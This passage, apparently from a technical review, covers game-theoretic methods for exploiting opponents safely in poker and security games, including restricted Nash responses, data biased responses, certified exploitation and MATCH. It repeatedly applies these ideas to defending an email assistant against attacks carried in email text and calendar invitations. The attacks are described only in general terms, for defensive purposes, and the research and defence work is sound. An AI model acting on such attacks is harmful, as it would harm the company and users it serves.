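The best responses did well against their own targets. The one for PsOpti4 won 137 mb/h, compared with a previous high of 75 against that program. They mostly lost to other opponents, sometimes by a lot. The best response to A60 lost 442 mb/h to PsOpti4 and 701 to A80. A60 is a terrible player, yet it beat all six of the best responses to other programs.

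The RNRs won less than the best responses did from the weakest targets. The RNR for A60 won 582 mb/h from it, about a quarter of what the best response won. But no RNR lost more than 45 mb/h to any opponent in the tournament.

The RNRs' advantage over CFR5 is less clear. CFR5 averaged 56 mb/h over the same eight opponents, counting its match against itself as 0. Only four of the seven RNRs beat that average, three of them by 3 mb/h or less. Differences that small could be luck, since the matches involving PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 were accurate only to about 20 mb/h.

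These averages include each RNR's match against its own target. Without that match, all seven RNRs did worse on average than CFR5 did against the same opponents. The shortfall was only 2 to 4 mb/h for the RNRs aimed at the three S programs, but 15 to 47 mb/h for the other four. So in this tournament, preparing for one program helped only if the player faced that program often enough.

The published results make it possible to work out how often that is. Suppose a player meets the target in some share of matches and the other seven opponents equally often in the rest. The strategy with the highest average result is then:

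| Target | CFR5 is best if the target's share is | RNR is best if the share is | Best response is best if the share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | below 31% | 31% to 80% | above 80% |
| A60 | below 8% | 8% to 23% | above 23% |

Against a strong program such as PsOpti4, the RNR is the best choice over a wide range. Against A60 the range is narrow, because a best response wins so much from A60 that it soon makes up for its losses to other opponents. But this calculation assumes that the other opponents play their usual strategies and don't try to beat the counter-strategy. An opponent who did try could win far more from a best response than these programs did.

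The RNRs were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long the solver ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 mb/h from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. The RNR to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the RNR to S1239. Johanson and colleagues attribute this to RNRs having to concentrate on general weaknesses, which similar programs are likely to share.

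The RNR for S1239 won slightly more from its target than the best response did. This was possible because both strategies were computed in a simplified game, using a model based on counts, and the "best response" was best only in that setting. It could not have happened with an exact model in the full game.

### What a little exploitability buys

For PsOpti4 and A80, Johanson and colleagues also computed RNRs over the whole range of p and plotted the gain against the model as a function of exploitability. Both curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. The best responses, at p = 1, were exploitable for several thousand mb/h, so a player using one could lose much more than by folding every hand. Lowering p slightly from 1 removed much of this exploitability and sacrificed only a small part of the gain.

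Such a curve can never bend the other way, because a player can always choose randomly between two strategies and do at least as well as a point on the straight line between them. The experiment's contribution was to show how sharp the bend is in a game as large as poker. A sharp bend makes a compromise worthwhile.

The useful values of p were quite different for the two programs. Five of the nine values plotted for PsOpti4 lie between 0.75 and 0.95, while five of the eleven for A80 lie between 0.40 and 0.60. This fits the theory because A80 makes bigger mistakes, so the RNR gains more for each unit of exploitability and starts to become exploitable at a lower p.

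### Two programs nobody had modelled

In the tournament, each counter-strategy had to play every opponent, whether or not it suited that opponent. A more realistic player would have several counter-strategies and switch between them. Johanson and colleagues tested this with the counter-strategies for PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, using the UCB1 algorithm to choose among the four during each match. UCB1 adds a bonus to each strategy's average winnings so far, with a larger bonus for strategies it has tried less often, and picks the one with the highest total. One version chose among four best responses and the other among four RNRs.

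Both versions played 1,000-hand matches against the four modelled programs and against two others, BluffBot and Monash, which had finished second and third in one event of the 2006 competition. Other people had developed these two independently, and none of the counter-strategies was based on them.

Against the modelled programs, both versions did better on average than a near-equilibrium strategy, but the version with best responses did so only because it won a huge amount from one opponent. It did worse than the near-equilibrium strategy against the other three. The version with RNRs did not lose to any of them. Against the two programs that had not been modelled, the best responses did poorly, while the RNRs won more than the near-equilibrium strategy.

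This is the closest the 2007 study comes to a test against unknown attackers, and the result is encouraging. A single RNR did worse than CFR5 against opponents other than its target, but four RNRs, with UCB1 choosing among them based on feedback during the match, did better than a near-equilibrium strategy even against unfamiliar programs. Presumably at least one of the four worked well against each of these programs, and UCB1 found it quickly enough.

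Two programs are a very small sample, though. The test used 50 matches per opponent, each played twice with the cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck. That is half the hands played in the tournament matches that were accurate to 20 mb/h, so the error here was probably nearer 30 mb/h. More importantly, nobody had built BluffBot or Monash to beat these counter-strategies, so they represent attackers the defender has not seen before, but not attackers who have studied the defence.

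### The worst opponent in the full game

The biggest weakness of the 2007 study is that it measured exploitability only in a simplified game, because full Texas hold'em was too large for the calculation. The target of 100 mb/h therefore applied only to the simplified game. In that game, each betting round has five groups of hands for every group in the round before, and neither player can distinguish two hands that have been in the same groups throughout, although a real opponent could. An opponent in the full game can do everything an opponent in the simplified game can and more, so the true exploitability was probably higher.

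Four years later, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues showed how large the difference can be. Examining every state of the full game would take ten years, even at three billion states per second. They avoided most of this work by reusing calculations for situations that look the same to an onlooker who sees only the public cards and the bets. They also treated equivalent suits as one and split the remaining work into 24,570 independent pieces. With 72 processors, finding the worst opponent for one strategy took just over a day.

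The researchers applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. The table also shows how each did against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mb/h) | Exploitability in the full game (mb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
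| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

All of these except PULPO were attempts at an equilibrium strategy, which would have an exploitability of 0. Even the best of them could lose 135 mb/h, more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win. An opponent would probably need to know the complete strategy in advance to win that much.

This was hard to predict from the match results. Hyperborean.TBR and PULPO both came within 10 mb/h of Rockhopper, but PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.TBR. In this respect, playing against other programs resembles testing an AI system with replayed attacks.

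Low exploitability did not guarantee success either. PULPO was designed to be somewhat more exploitable so that it could win more from weak opponents, and it won the event whose goal was to win as much as possible from the whole field.

The 2011 study did not include the RNRs from 2007, but its results suggest that 100 mb/h was far too low for them. It measured two near-equilibrium strategies for the simplified games behind Polaris, a program that played human experts in 2008, and found that they were exploitable for 235 and 267 mb/h in the full game. Those simplified games had 266 million and 115 million information sets. A game with five groups per round, like the one used in 2007, has only 3.6 million, according to *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014). Since larger simplified games consistently produced less exploitable strategies, the 2007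 RNRs were probably exploitable for several hundred mb/h.

The simplified game doesn't understate every strategy's exploitability by the same amount, so it can rank strategies wrongly, and an RNR computed in it may not be the best compromise in the full game. Some of Polaris's strategies came from games with altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning, which made them play more aggressively. An equilibrium strategy for the simplified game should be less exploitable than these, but in the full game it was slightly more exploitable, at 235 mb/h compared with 227 and 228 for two aggressive strategies from a simplified game of the same size.

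As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, apparently because the strategy was adapting to peculiarities of the simplified game. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a system keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. A developer who repeatedly tests an AI system with the same attacking program could run into the same problem.

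One remedy is to let the opponent in the calculation see more detail than the defender does. According to Bard and colleagues, a method that gives the opponent full detail finds the least exploitable strategy available to a defender with a simplified view, but the resulting strategies tended to win less against real programs. They therefore tried intermediate levels of detail and found combinations whose counter-strategies won more from their targets and were less exploitable in the full game than those from the usual method, which gives both sides the same view.

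### Faster ways to compute the response

Computing an RNR for Texas hold'em took less than a day in 2007, but every change to the model or to p meant starting again. Later researchers tried to make the method faster so that players could use it in larger games or update it during play.

Ponsen and colleagues used a sampling solver that follows one randomly chosen line of play at a time and updates the strategy only for the situations along that line. It learned faster than the standard method in several smaller games, including a bidding game and a pursuit game set in the dark. In Texas hold'em, it quickly found strategies that won more from the modelled opponents than an equilibrium strategy did. Ponsen and colleagues also replaced the table of counts with a decision tree, which can generalise from one situation to similar ones.

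Other methods start with a strategy for the whole game and improve it during play by recalculating only the part the players have reached. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, safe exploitation search (SES). SES uses the opponent model only to estimate which cards the opponent is likely to hold when the recalculation starts, and assumes that the opponent will play well from then on.

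In Flop Hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, SES won more than RNRs and was less exploitable with 10 seconds of computing time per round, because the RNR solver could not finish in that time. With about 190 seconds per round, the RNRs won about as much as SES but were still much more exploitable. This is mainly a comparison of speed, and SES also relied on a strategy for the whole game that it had computed beforehand.

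A further experiment used a slightly wrong model of the opponent to compare SES with a search that, like an RNR, assumed the opponent would follow the model for the rest of the hand. When both methods put a weight of 0.7 on exploiting the opponent, the full-model search lost an average of 27 units per hand and had an exploitability of 134, while SES won 6 and had an exploitability of 42. At full weight, the exploitability was 981 for the full-model search and 55 for SES. SES was much less vulnerable to errors in the model because it used less of it.

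It also limits what SES can gain. In a later version of their 2021 paper, Milec and colleagues found that in Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game, SES gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy, meaning the one that does best against the modelled opponent. This is a demanding comparison because an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability by definition. Milec and colleagues could calculate the best one only because Leduc is small. In a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors, SES gained nothing because the game has no hidden cards, which made its estimate of the opponent's hand useless.

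Milec and colleagues' own method also looks only a few moves ahead, but it assumes that the opponent follows the model within that range with probability p, as in an ordinary RNR. In Leduc, it could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. This is probably the clearest evidence that a small risk can be worth taking, because the comparison is with the best that a completely safe player could do. However, the opponents were weak, and the method had an exact copy of each one's strategy. Some opponents came from solvers that the team had stopped after a few steps, and others played at random.

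In no-limit Texas hold'em, where players can bet any amount, the team tested only the fully exploitative version, with p = 1. It won 1.774 big blinds per hand from SlumBot, a common benchmark program that would have lost only 0.75 per hand by folding every time. This shows how vulnerable a respectable program can be to an opponent with a copy of its strategy, but not how well an RNR would work in a game of that size.

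The 2021 method looks ahead only a few moves and assumes that the opponent will play perfectly after that, so it cannot prepare to exploit later mistakes. Milec and colleagues show this in their 2025 paper with a tiny game of Battleships, in which each player hides one ship on a grid of four squares. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so hiding the ship there wins every time. The method missed this when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, but found it when it looked three ahead.

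When the new method reaches the limit of its search, each player chooses from a short list of complete plans for the rest of the game, and the modelled opponent's list contains only the modelled strategy. The method found the winning square at every search depth in the small game, and also found it on a 25-square board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of play. In Leduc, it gained 4.2 chips per hand from one opponent that made its mistakes late, compared with 1 for the older method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.48 to 2.54.

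The short list makes the method practical but weakens the protection against a free attacker. In Leduc, the list had only two plans, one very passive and one very aggressive, and the method could no longer find an unexploitable strategy at any p. A longer list would help, but even a medium-sized game of Battleships has about 10²⁵ plans, so someone has to decide which ones to include, much as the email company had to decide which families of attack to prepare for.

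## Card-game experiments in which the opponent had to be learned from observations

In the 2007 experiments, each counter-strategy came from a model based on about a million hands or more. Few players see that many hands from one opponent. A model built from fewer hands contains more errors, and an RNR does not adjust for where they are. It applies the same p to situations where the opponent has acted thousands of times and to situations where it has never acted.

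### Overfitting to the model

Johanson and Bowling studied this problem in the same simplified version of limit Texas hold'em. Their target closely resembled Orange, a program that had played in a match between humans and computers. Like some of Polaris's strategies, Orange's came from a game with a 7% bonus for winning, but it was still close to an equilibrium strategy for ordinary poker. Even a perfect counter-strategy in the simplified game could win only 28 mb/h from it, which left little room for modelling errors.

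As in the 2007 study, they built the model by counting Orange's actions with all the cards face up, and assumed Orange would call wherever they had not seen it act. They computed restricted Nash responses for nine values of p from 0 to 1 and tested them against the model and Orange itself.

With a million observed hands, raising p increased the gain against the model, as it must in theory, but markedly reduced the gain against the real Orange. The RNRs had overfitted to mistakes that existed only in the model. With fewer than about 100,000 hands, raising p made the strategies both more exploitable and less profitable, and they earned less from Orange than an equilibrium strategy did. A player with so little data would have done best to set p to 0.

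The source of the hands mattered as much as their number. The million hands came from matches against Probe, the trivial player from the 2007 study that calls or raises at random and never folds. When Johanson and Bowling instead used a million hands of Orange playing against itself, the data were useless for computing an RNR. An RNR plays differently from Orange, so it leads the game into situations that self-play rarely or never produces. In those situations the model consists mostly of the default call, and a defender with a high p relies on a call that the real Orange may not make. Because Probe never folded, Orange had to act in every situation that its own strategy allowed it to reach.

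An attack log can have the same weakness if a new defence pushes attackers towards methods they seldom needed against the old one.

### A separate weight for each decision

Johanson and Bowling's solution was the data biased response (DBR). In the RNR's restricted game, one coin toss decides whether the opponent follows the model for the whole hand. In the DBR's game there is a new toss at every decision point, and the odds depend on how much evidence the defender has about that point. If P(I) is the weight on the model at decision point I, the opponent takes action a with probability

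σ₂(I, a) = P(I) × σ_fix(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) × σ₂′(I, a),

where σ₂′ is the free attacker's strategy. As before, the DBR is the defender's equilibrium strategy in this game.

The experiments used four rules for converting n, the number of times the opponent has been observed acting at a decision point, into a weight. All four set the weight to 0 when n is 0. The defender then assumes the worst at that point, so the model no longer needs a default action. P_max is the highest weight allowed at any decision point and serves the same purpose as p.

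| Rule | Weight on the model after n observations | Did the DBR overfit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | P_max from the first observation | Yes |
| 10-Step | 0 below 10 observations, then P_max | No |
| 0–10 Linear | P_max × n/10 up to 10 observations, then P_max | No |
| Curve | P_max × n/(s + n), with s = 1 in the tests | No |

The failure of the 1-Step rule shows that the default call was only part of the problem. If the defender has seen the opponent act once in a situation, and the opponent raised, the model predicts that it will always raise there. The other three rules did not overfit even when P_max was 1.

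Johanson and Bowling repeated the other two tests with the linear rule. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, DBR gained very little over an equilibrium strategy, but it also became only marginally more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. DBR now produced useful counter-strategies from self-play data, although data from Probe still produced better ones. It fixed all three of RNR's faults, mostly by preventing the harm a poor model can do.

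The curve rule also has a justification in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might use, and updates it with each observation. A common choice is a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. Suppose the prior is worth s imaginary observations at some decision point. After n real observations, the expected probability of an action is

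[n/(s + n)] × observed frequency + [s/(s + n)] × prior frequency.

This has the same form as the opponent's strategy in the DBR's game when P_max is 1, with the observed frequency as the model and the free attacker in place of the prior. Letting the free attacker choose any strategy therefore has the same effect as letting an adversary choose the prior. Johanson and Bowling prove that the DBR with weights n/(s + n) has the best guaranteed expected result over all sets of independent Dirichlet priors worth at most s observations at each decision point. Priors worth less than s add no new opponent strategies, because the free attacker can imitate them by sometimes copying the observed frequencies.

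Rock-paper-scissors has one decision point, so a DBR is an RNR with p = n/(s + n). If s = 10 and the opponent's observed moves stay at half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, the weight p reaches 2/3 after 20 rounds and 8/9 after 80. The defender's strategy changes at these two thresholds. The defender plays uniformly for the first 20 rounds, then plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and after 80 rounds always plays paper. Setting P_max to 0.8 would prevent the switch to always playing paper.

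The cap matters because the theorem assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed. Ten thousand observations push n/(s + n) close to 1 even if the opponent has since changed its strategy. DBR also lacks RNR's main guarantee, that no equally safe strategy gains more against the model. The proof does not apply because, with a toss at every decision, the defender's result is no longer a plain average of the results against the model and the free attacker.

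*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between the two methods when it tested them in Leduc hold'em against opponents not used for tuning. DBR gained more than RNR from weak opponents (0.049 versus 0.041) but was also more exploitable (0.064 versus 0.058). The margins of error overlap for both measures. When the opponent changed its style during a session, both methods needed 27 or 28 hands to recover.

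Hu and colleagues' program recovered in 9 hands. It compares the opponent's recent behaviour with the longer record and returns to a near-equilibrium strategy when the two diverge. It also limits how far it may depart from that strategy over a session. With a high limit, it gained 0.075 from weak opponents and lost 0.020 against its most damaging opponent. Without a limit, it gained 0.104 but lost 0.092.

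### Checking a strategy before playing it

A DBR depends on the defender choosing sensible weights, and it doesn't limit how much the defender can lose if the weights are poor. Li and Huang built a program that learns about its opponent during play and calculates the most it could lose with a new strategy before using it.

In Leduc hold'em, the program tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds a particular private card when facing a raise, and puts a confidence interval around each. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if one keeps checking them and stops at a convenient moment, so Li and Huang use a kind that remains valid however often the program checks them. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a session is at most 5%.

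The program treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. For example, if an equilibrium player would fold 20% of the time in some situation and the interval for this opponent is 45% to 75%, the program models the opponent as folding 25 points too often. This is the smallest deviation in the interval, although the best single estimate is 40 points.

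At six points in an 800-hand session, the program solves a restricted game against the updated model, starting from its current value of p. It then searches the entire original game for the reply that would make the resulting strategy lose the most. If that loss exceeds the limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program lowers p and tries again. Otherwise, it tries up to two higher values of p. Because this check does not use the model, the limit holds even if the model is inaccurate.

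Li and Huang tested the program against 24 opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium play in many situations. The gains below are in chips per hand, measured over the last fifth of each session.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited, out of 24 | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 | Not certified |
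| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with certificate | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the opponent's exact strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays an equilibrium strategy until occasional test hands prove that a suspected weakness is profitable, and then switches to a full best response. It often never switched, and it lost money to three opponents because it kept playing test hands. The coin toss gained slightly more than the certified program but was almost 14 times as exploitable. Against these opponents, fixing p at 0.5 worked nearly as well as adjusting it.

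The certified program won about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge could have won. Part of the shortfall comes from the safety limit. On a subset of six opponents, doubling the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 raised the gain from 0.160 to 0.234. The rest comes from not knowing the opponent, since the program found nothing it could profitably exploit in 11 of the 24 opponents.

### Opponents who tried to trick the program

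Li and Huang also tested the program against three opponents that adapted. One computed a perfect reply whenever the program changed its strategy. Another was a decoy, which showed an obvious weakness until the program began to exploit it and then switched to the perfect reply. The third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before it started making mistakes.

The decoy used the same trick that defeats fictitious play. The program raised p in response to the false weakness, but it lost an average of only 0.009 chips per hand over the whole session, compared with 1.25 for the same program without the limit. Against the opponent that always had a perfect reply, the program's worst expected result was a loss of 0.0633 chips on one hand, exactly the loss that hand's certificate allowed.

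Li and Huang ran these tests in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, and a small version of Liar's Dice. In all 36,000 hands, the expected loss stayed within the certificate, with a small allowance for solver error. This is good evidence that the software works, but it adds little to the argument for the method. A certificate is by definition the largest loss any opponent could cause, so a violation would have meant a mistake in the calculation.

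This limit does not fall after losses, unlike the one in McCracken and Bowling's method, so an opponent who could keep the program losing at the limit would win 120 chips in 800 hands.

The program's profit depended on the amount of data, but its safety did not. The program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations for each type of situation. In a separate test with longer sessions, it found an exploitable weakness in 1 of the 12 slightly flawed Leduc opponents after 800 hands, in 5 after 2,400 and in 7 after 5,000.

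A program can miss even a large weakness if it rarely comes up. Li and Huang designed opponents for five-rank Leduc that played perfectly except for isolated blunders, and three met the criteria set in advance for the test. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each, but the program won nothing in 800 hands. The opponents blundered only when they held a pair and faced a bet, and the program did not see this often enough while playing its cautious strategy.

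### When a fold hides the cards

Davis, Waugh and Bowling (2018) point out in *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* that the 2007 and 2009 experiments gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that it sees the opponent's cards after every hand. In real poker, the opponent's cards normally appear only at a showdown, when neither player has folded.

The obvious way to model such an opponent is to use only the hands that reach a showdown. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, shows what goes wrong. Let R be the event that the cards appear. As the number of hands grows, the estimated share of action a in a given situation approaches

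[P(R given a) / P(R)] × true share of a,

where every probability is for an opponent holding particular cards in that situation. The estimate is right only if the cards are equally likely to appear after every action the opponent takes.

For example, suppose that an opponent with a weak hand faces a bet and folds 50% of the time, calls 30% and raises 20%. A call leads to a showdown. After a raise, the defender folds half the time, so only half of those hands reach a showdown. The opponent's cards are therefore revealed in 40% of cases.

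| Action with a weak hand | True share | Chance that the cards appear | Share among the hands shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Call | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Raise | 20% | 50% | 25% |

In the showdown data, a player who folds half of these hands appears never to fold. With more showdown data, the confidence interval around the estimate narrows and eventually excludes the true value. In Guo's simulations with 100,000 hands, the estimates from showdowns contradicted the public record of folds, calls and raises in all 40 cases.

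The public record is accurate, but it omits cards that are never revealed at a showdown. One opponent might fold half of their weak hands and none of their strong ones, while another folds half of their strong hands and none of their weak ones. If weak and strong hands are equally common, both opponents fold a quarter of the time. A defender with a medium hand would much rather bet against the second, who calls mostly with weak hands. But if the defender's usual strategy never reaches a showdown in this situation, the defender can't tell the two opponents apart, however many hands they play.

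The solution is to make sure the cards appear whenever the opponent does not fold. If the defender in the example calls every raise, 1,000 weak hands produce 300 calls and 200 raises, all with the cards shown. Because the deck determines how often the opponent receives a weak hand, the missing 500 must be folds.

Davis and colleagues collected data with a player that never folds, much like Probe, and put confidence intervals around the frequencies of betting sequences and showdowns. They then computed the strategy with the best guaranteed result against every opponent consistent with those intervals. In Leduc hold'em, using 99% intervals, fewer than 200 observed hands were enough to do consistently better than an equilibrium strategy. As data accumulate, however, the computed strategy approaches a best response and becomes as exploitable as one. The player that never folds is also easy to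 exploit while it collects data.

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives an algorithm that treats a fold as evidence about every hand the opponent might have held. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the algorithm earned an average of 0.573 per hand after 3,000 hands, compared with the 0.576 that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have earned. Its model will eventually approach the opponent's true strategy if that strategy is fixed, different strategies would produce different observations, and every decision point keeps coming up. A defender that has started to exploit an opponent can break the last condition by steering play away from the situations it still needs to learn about.

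Ganzfried also shows that a popular shortcut can fail even with unlimited data. The shortcut is to choose a few candidate strategies in advance and weight them by how well they fit the observations. For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might play uniformly while the three candidates, with the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in that order, are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Equal weights would give the true strategy, but the first candidate fits uniform play slightly better than the others. After 300 rounds split evenly among the three moves, it is over 600 times as probable as the next best, so the method converges on a strategy that plays rock too rarely.

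### Gathering information safely

Guo's method also limits what a defender can lose while gathering information. It starts from a strategy with a known guaranteed result and lets the guarantee fall by at most ρ. Every later strategy must stay within this limit, including probes, which the defender plays only to reveal the opponent's cards.

For each decision point, Guo calculates how often a safe strategy can reach it. This is its safe observation capacity, κ, which leaves out the opponent's own choices. If π is the chance that the opponent also plays towards that point and then does not fold, the number of hands needed to estimate the opponent's behaviour there to within ±ε is roughly proportional to

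1/(κ × π × ε²).

With κ = 0.01, π = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 80,000 hands, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Allowing more risk increases κ, but with diminishing returns. If the starting guarantee rules out visiting a decision point, then for small ρ, halving the permitted risk doubles the number of hands needed.

Guo tested the method on a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, with a million hands per session and a ρ of 0.5 chips. The program spent a fifth of the hands looking for unusual frequencies in the public record, and the rest on probes aimed at the situations where it had found them. It then computed the strategy with the best guarantee against every opponent consistent with the data. The table compares this method with using the public record alone and with choosing probe targets at random. In each cell, the first number is the gain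 the program could guarantee against a fixed opponent with 90% confidence, and the second is its actual gain.

| Opponent's weakness | Public record only | Random probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the last round | 0.485 / 0.688 | 0.588 / 0.765 | 0.692 / 0.810 |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.045 / 0.080 | 0.071 / 0.138 | 0.093 / 0.126 |
| Calls incorrectly | 0.232 / 0.310 | 0.294 / 0.397 | 0.297 / 0.377 |

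Both kinds of probing helped with all three opponents. Targeted probing always produced the highest guarantee, but random probing earned slightly more in practice against two of them.

Targeting can also miss weaknesses that leave the public record unchanged. To test this, Guo built an opponent that swapped some folds and calls between strong and weak hands but kept every public frequency the same. Using only the public record, the program could not guarantee any gain against this opponent, however many hands it saw. A fixed set of probes, chosen without looking at the public record, detected the opponent in all 30 trials and raised no false alarm in 30 trials against a normal one. The program could then guarantee a result of 0.655 chips, compared with −0.065 from the public record and a maximum of 0.815 for any safe strategy.

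Such opponents may be rare unless someone designs them. Across 54 simulated opponents with more ordinary flaws, the public record alone was enough to guarantee a median of 73% of the gain that was safely available. Guo's estimates also assume that the opponent does not change in response to the probes. The limit on losses holds without this assumption, but an opponent who recognised a probe could behave differently until the probe ended.

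### What remains without a computable worst case

Li and Huang's certificates and Guo's limit both require a calculation over everything an opponent could do. For full limit Texas hold'em, the comparable calculation took a day on 72 processors, so a program could not repeat it several times during a match. For larger games, *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that practical measures of exploitability give only lower bounds. A certificate has to be an upper bound. Finding a reply that wins 0.05 chips per hand proves that the strategy can lose at least that much, but another reply might still win 2 chips per hand.

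Hu and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly in Leduc, where their adaptive program was more exploitable (0.026) than the near-equilibrium strategy it started from (0.016). In a simplified form of no-limit Texas hold'em, they instead searched for damaging replies, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the adaptive program appeared to be the safer of the two. That result is hard to interpret, because the adaptive program may have been safer in that game or the search may have been worse at finding its weaknesses.

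The methods for deciding how far to trust a model carry over to red-teaming more easily. Suppose the email company has logged 400 attacks through email text and 4 through calendar invitations. With s = 10, the curve rule gives a weight of 0.98 to the company's record of which tricks attackers use in email text, but only 0.29 to its record for calendar invitations. The remaining 0.71 would go to preparing for the most damaging calendar attack its testers could find. That attack may not be the worst possible, but the company would at least avoid treating four examples as a reliable pattern.

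The company could also probe, perhaps with a decoy mailbox that appears to go along with every attack. It would risk less than a poker player does by probing, because the mailbox need not contain anything valuable. But the company cannot count the attacks it missed the way Guo can count hidden folds. The number of weak hands dealt from a deck is predictable, whereas the company does not know how many attacks of each kind arrived and so cannot subtract the ones it noticed.

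To cap its losses, the company would need a restriction that holds whatever the attacker does. If the payment system, which the assistant cannot change, refuses to send more than $500 a day on the assistant's instructions, attacks on the assistant cannot cost the company more than $500 a day through these payments. The company can rely on that figure without a model of the attackers or a list of their methods, but it covers only the kind of damage the restriction controls.

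## Experiments and field data with human attackers

The opponents in the card games were computer programs, and most of them played one fixed strategy. Human attackers misjudge risks, change their minds and talk to each other. Researchers also can't get an exact copy of a human attacker's strategy. They have studied human attackers mainly in online games with small cash payments and in wildlife parks where rangers try to stop poachers.

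### Guards, gates and imperfect attackers

Both lines of research use security games, the kind of Stackelberg game in which Gan and colleagues studied deception. The defender chooses how likely each target is to have a guard, and the attacker learns these probabilities by watching and then picks one target. If x is the chance that a target has a guard, the attacker's expected result from attacking it is

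x × penalty + (1 − x) × reward.

The defender's expected result has the same form, with a reward for stopping the attack and a penalty for missing it. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) report in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* that Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on such a game to schedule its security staff since 2007, and that the US Federal Air Marshals have used one since 2009.

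Early programs of this kind assumed that the attacker always picks the best target and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender can lose more when this assumption is wrong. In Gan and colleagues' example, the attacker values target A three times as highly as B. Under the best plan against a perfect attacker, the defender loses 0.25 on average if the attacker picks A, but 0.75 if the attacker picks B.

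Quantal response is a model of people who choose better options more often but not always. If uᵢ is the attacker's expected result from target i, the model predicts an attack on that target with probability

exp(λuᵢ) / Σ exp(λuⱼ), summed over all targets j.

The parameter λ measures how closely people follow their own interests. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best target. With λ = 0.76, an estimate from early experiments, someone choosing between two targets that differ by one point picks the better one 68% of the time.

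The method called BRQR computes the defender's best response to this prediction. Like an RNR with p = 1, it assumes that its attacker model is entirely correct, but the modelled attacker reacts to the defence, unlike the RNR's fixed attacker.

### Limiting the damage without a model

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argued that data on real attackers are usually too scarce and noisy to support such a model. Their method, MATCH, starts from a perfectly rational attacker and limits the damage if the real one chooses something else. For every other target, the defender's extra loss must satisfy

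extra loss to the defender ≤ β × what the attacker gives up by choosing that target.

Subject to this limit, MATCH maximises the defender's result against the rational attacker. When β = 0 the defender gets the best guaranteed result (maximin), and when β is very large the limit stops mattering. Applied to the example with two targets, the methods give these plans:

| Method | Chance of a guard on A | Defender's result if A is the target | Defender's result if B is the target |
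|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational attacker | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.76 | 0.63 | −0.37 | −0.63 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Under the MATCH plan, an attacker who chooses B instead of A gives up a third of a point, and the defender loses an extra third of a point, which is exactly the loss that β = 1 allows.

In both MATCH and an RNR, one parameter moves the defender between full caution and full trust in a prediction. But an RNR's exploitability is a single limit on the defender's loss that applies to every opponent, including one who only wants to do harm. MATCH's limit rises with the amount the attacker gives up, so it protects well against an attacker's small mistakes but poorly against someone willing to accept a large loss to hurt the defender.

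MATCH also cannot exploit an opponent's habits, because it predicts the opponent's play without using data. In a zero-sum game, the rational attacker's best choice is the worst one for the defender, so MATCH gives a maximin strategy for any value of β. Against the player who chooses rock half the time, it would play each move equally often and gain nothing.

### The first large comparison

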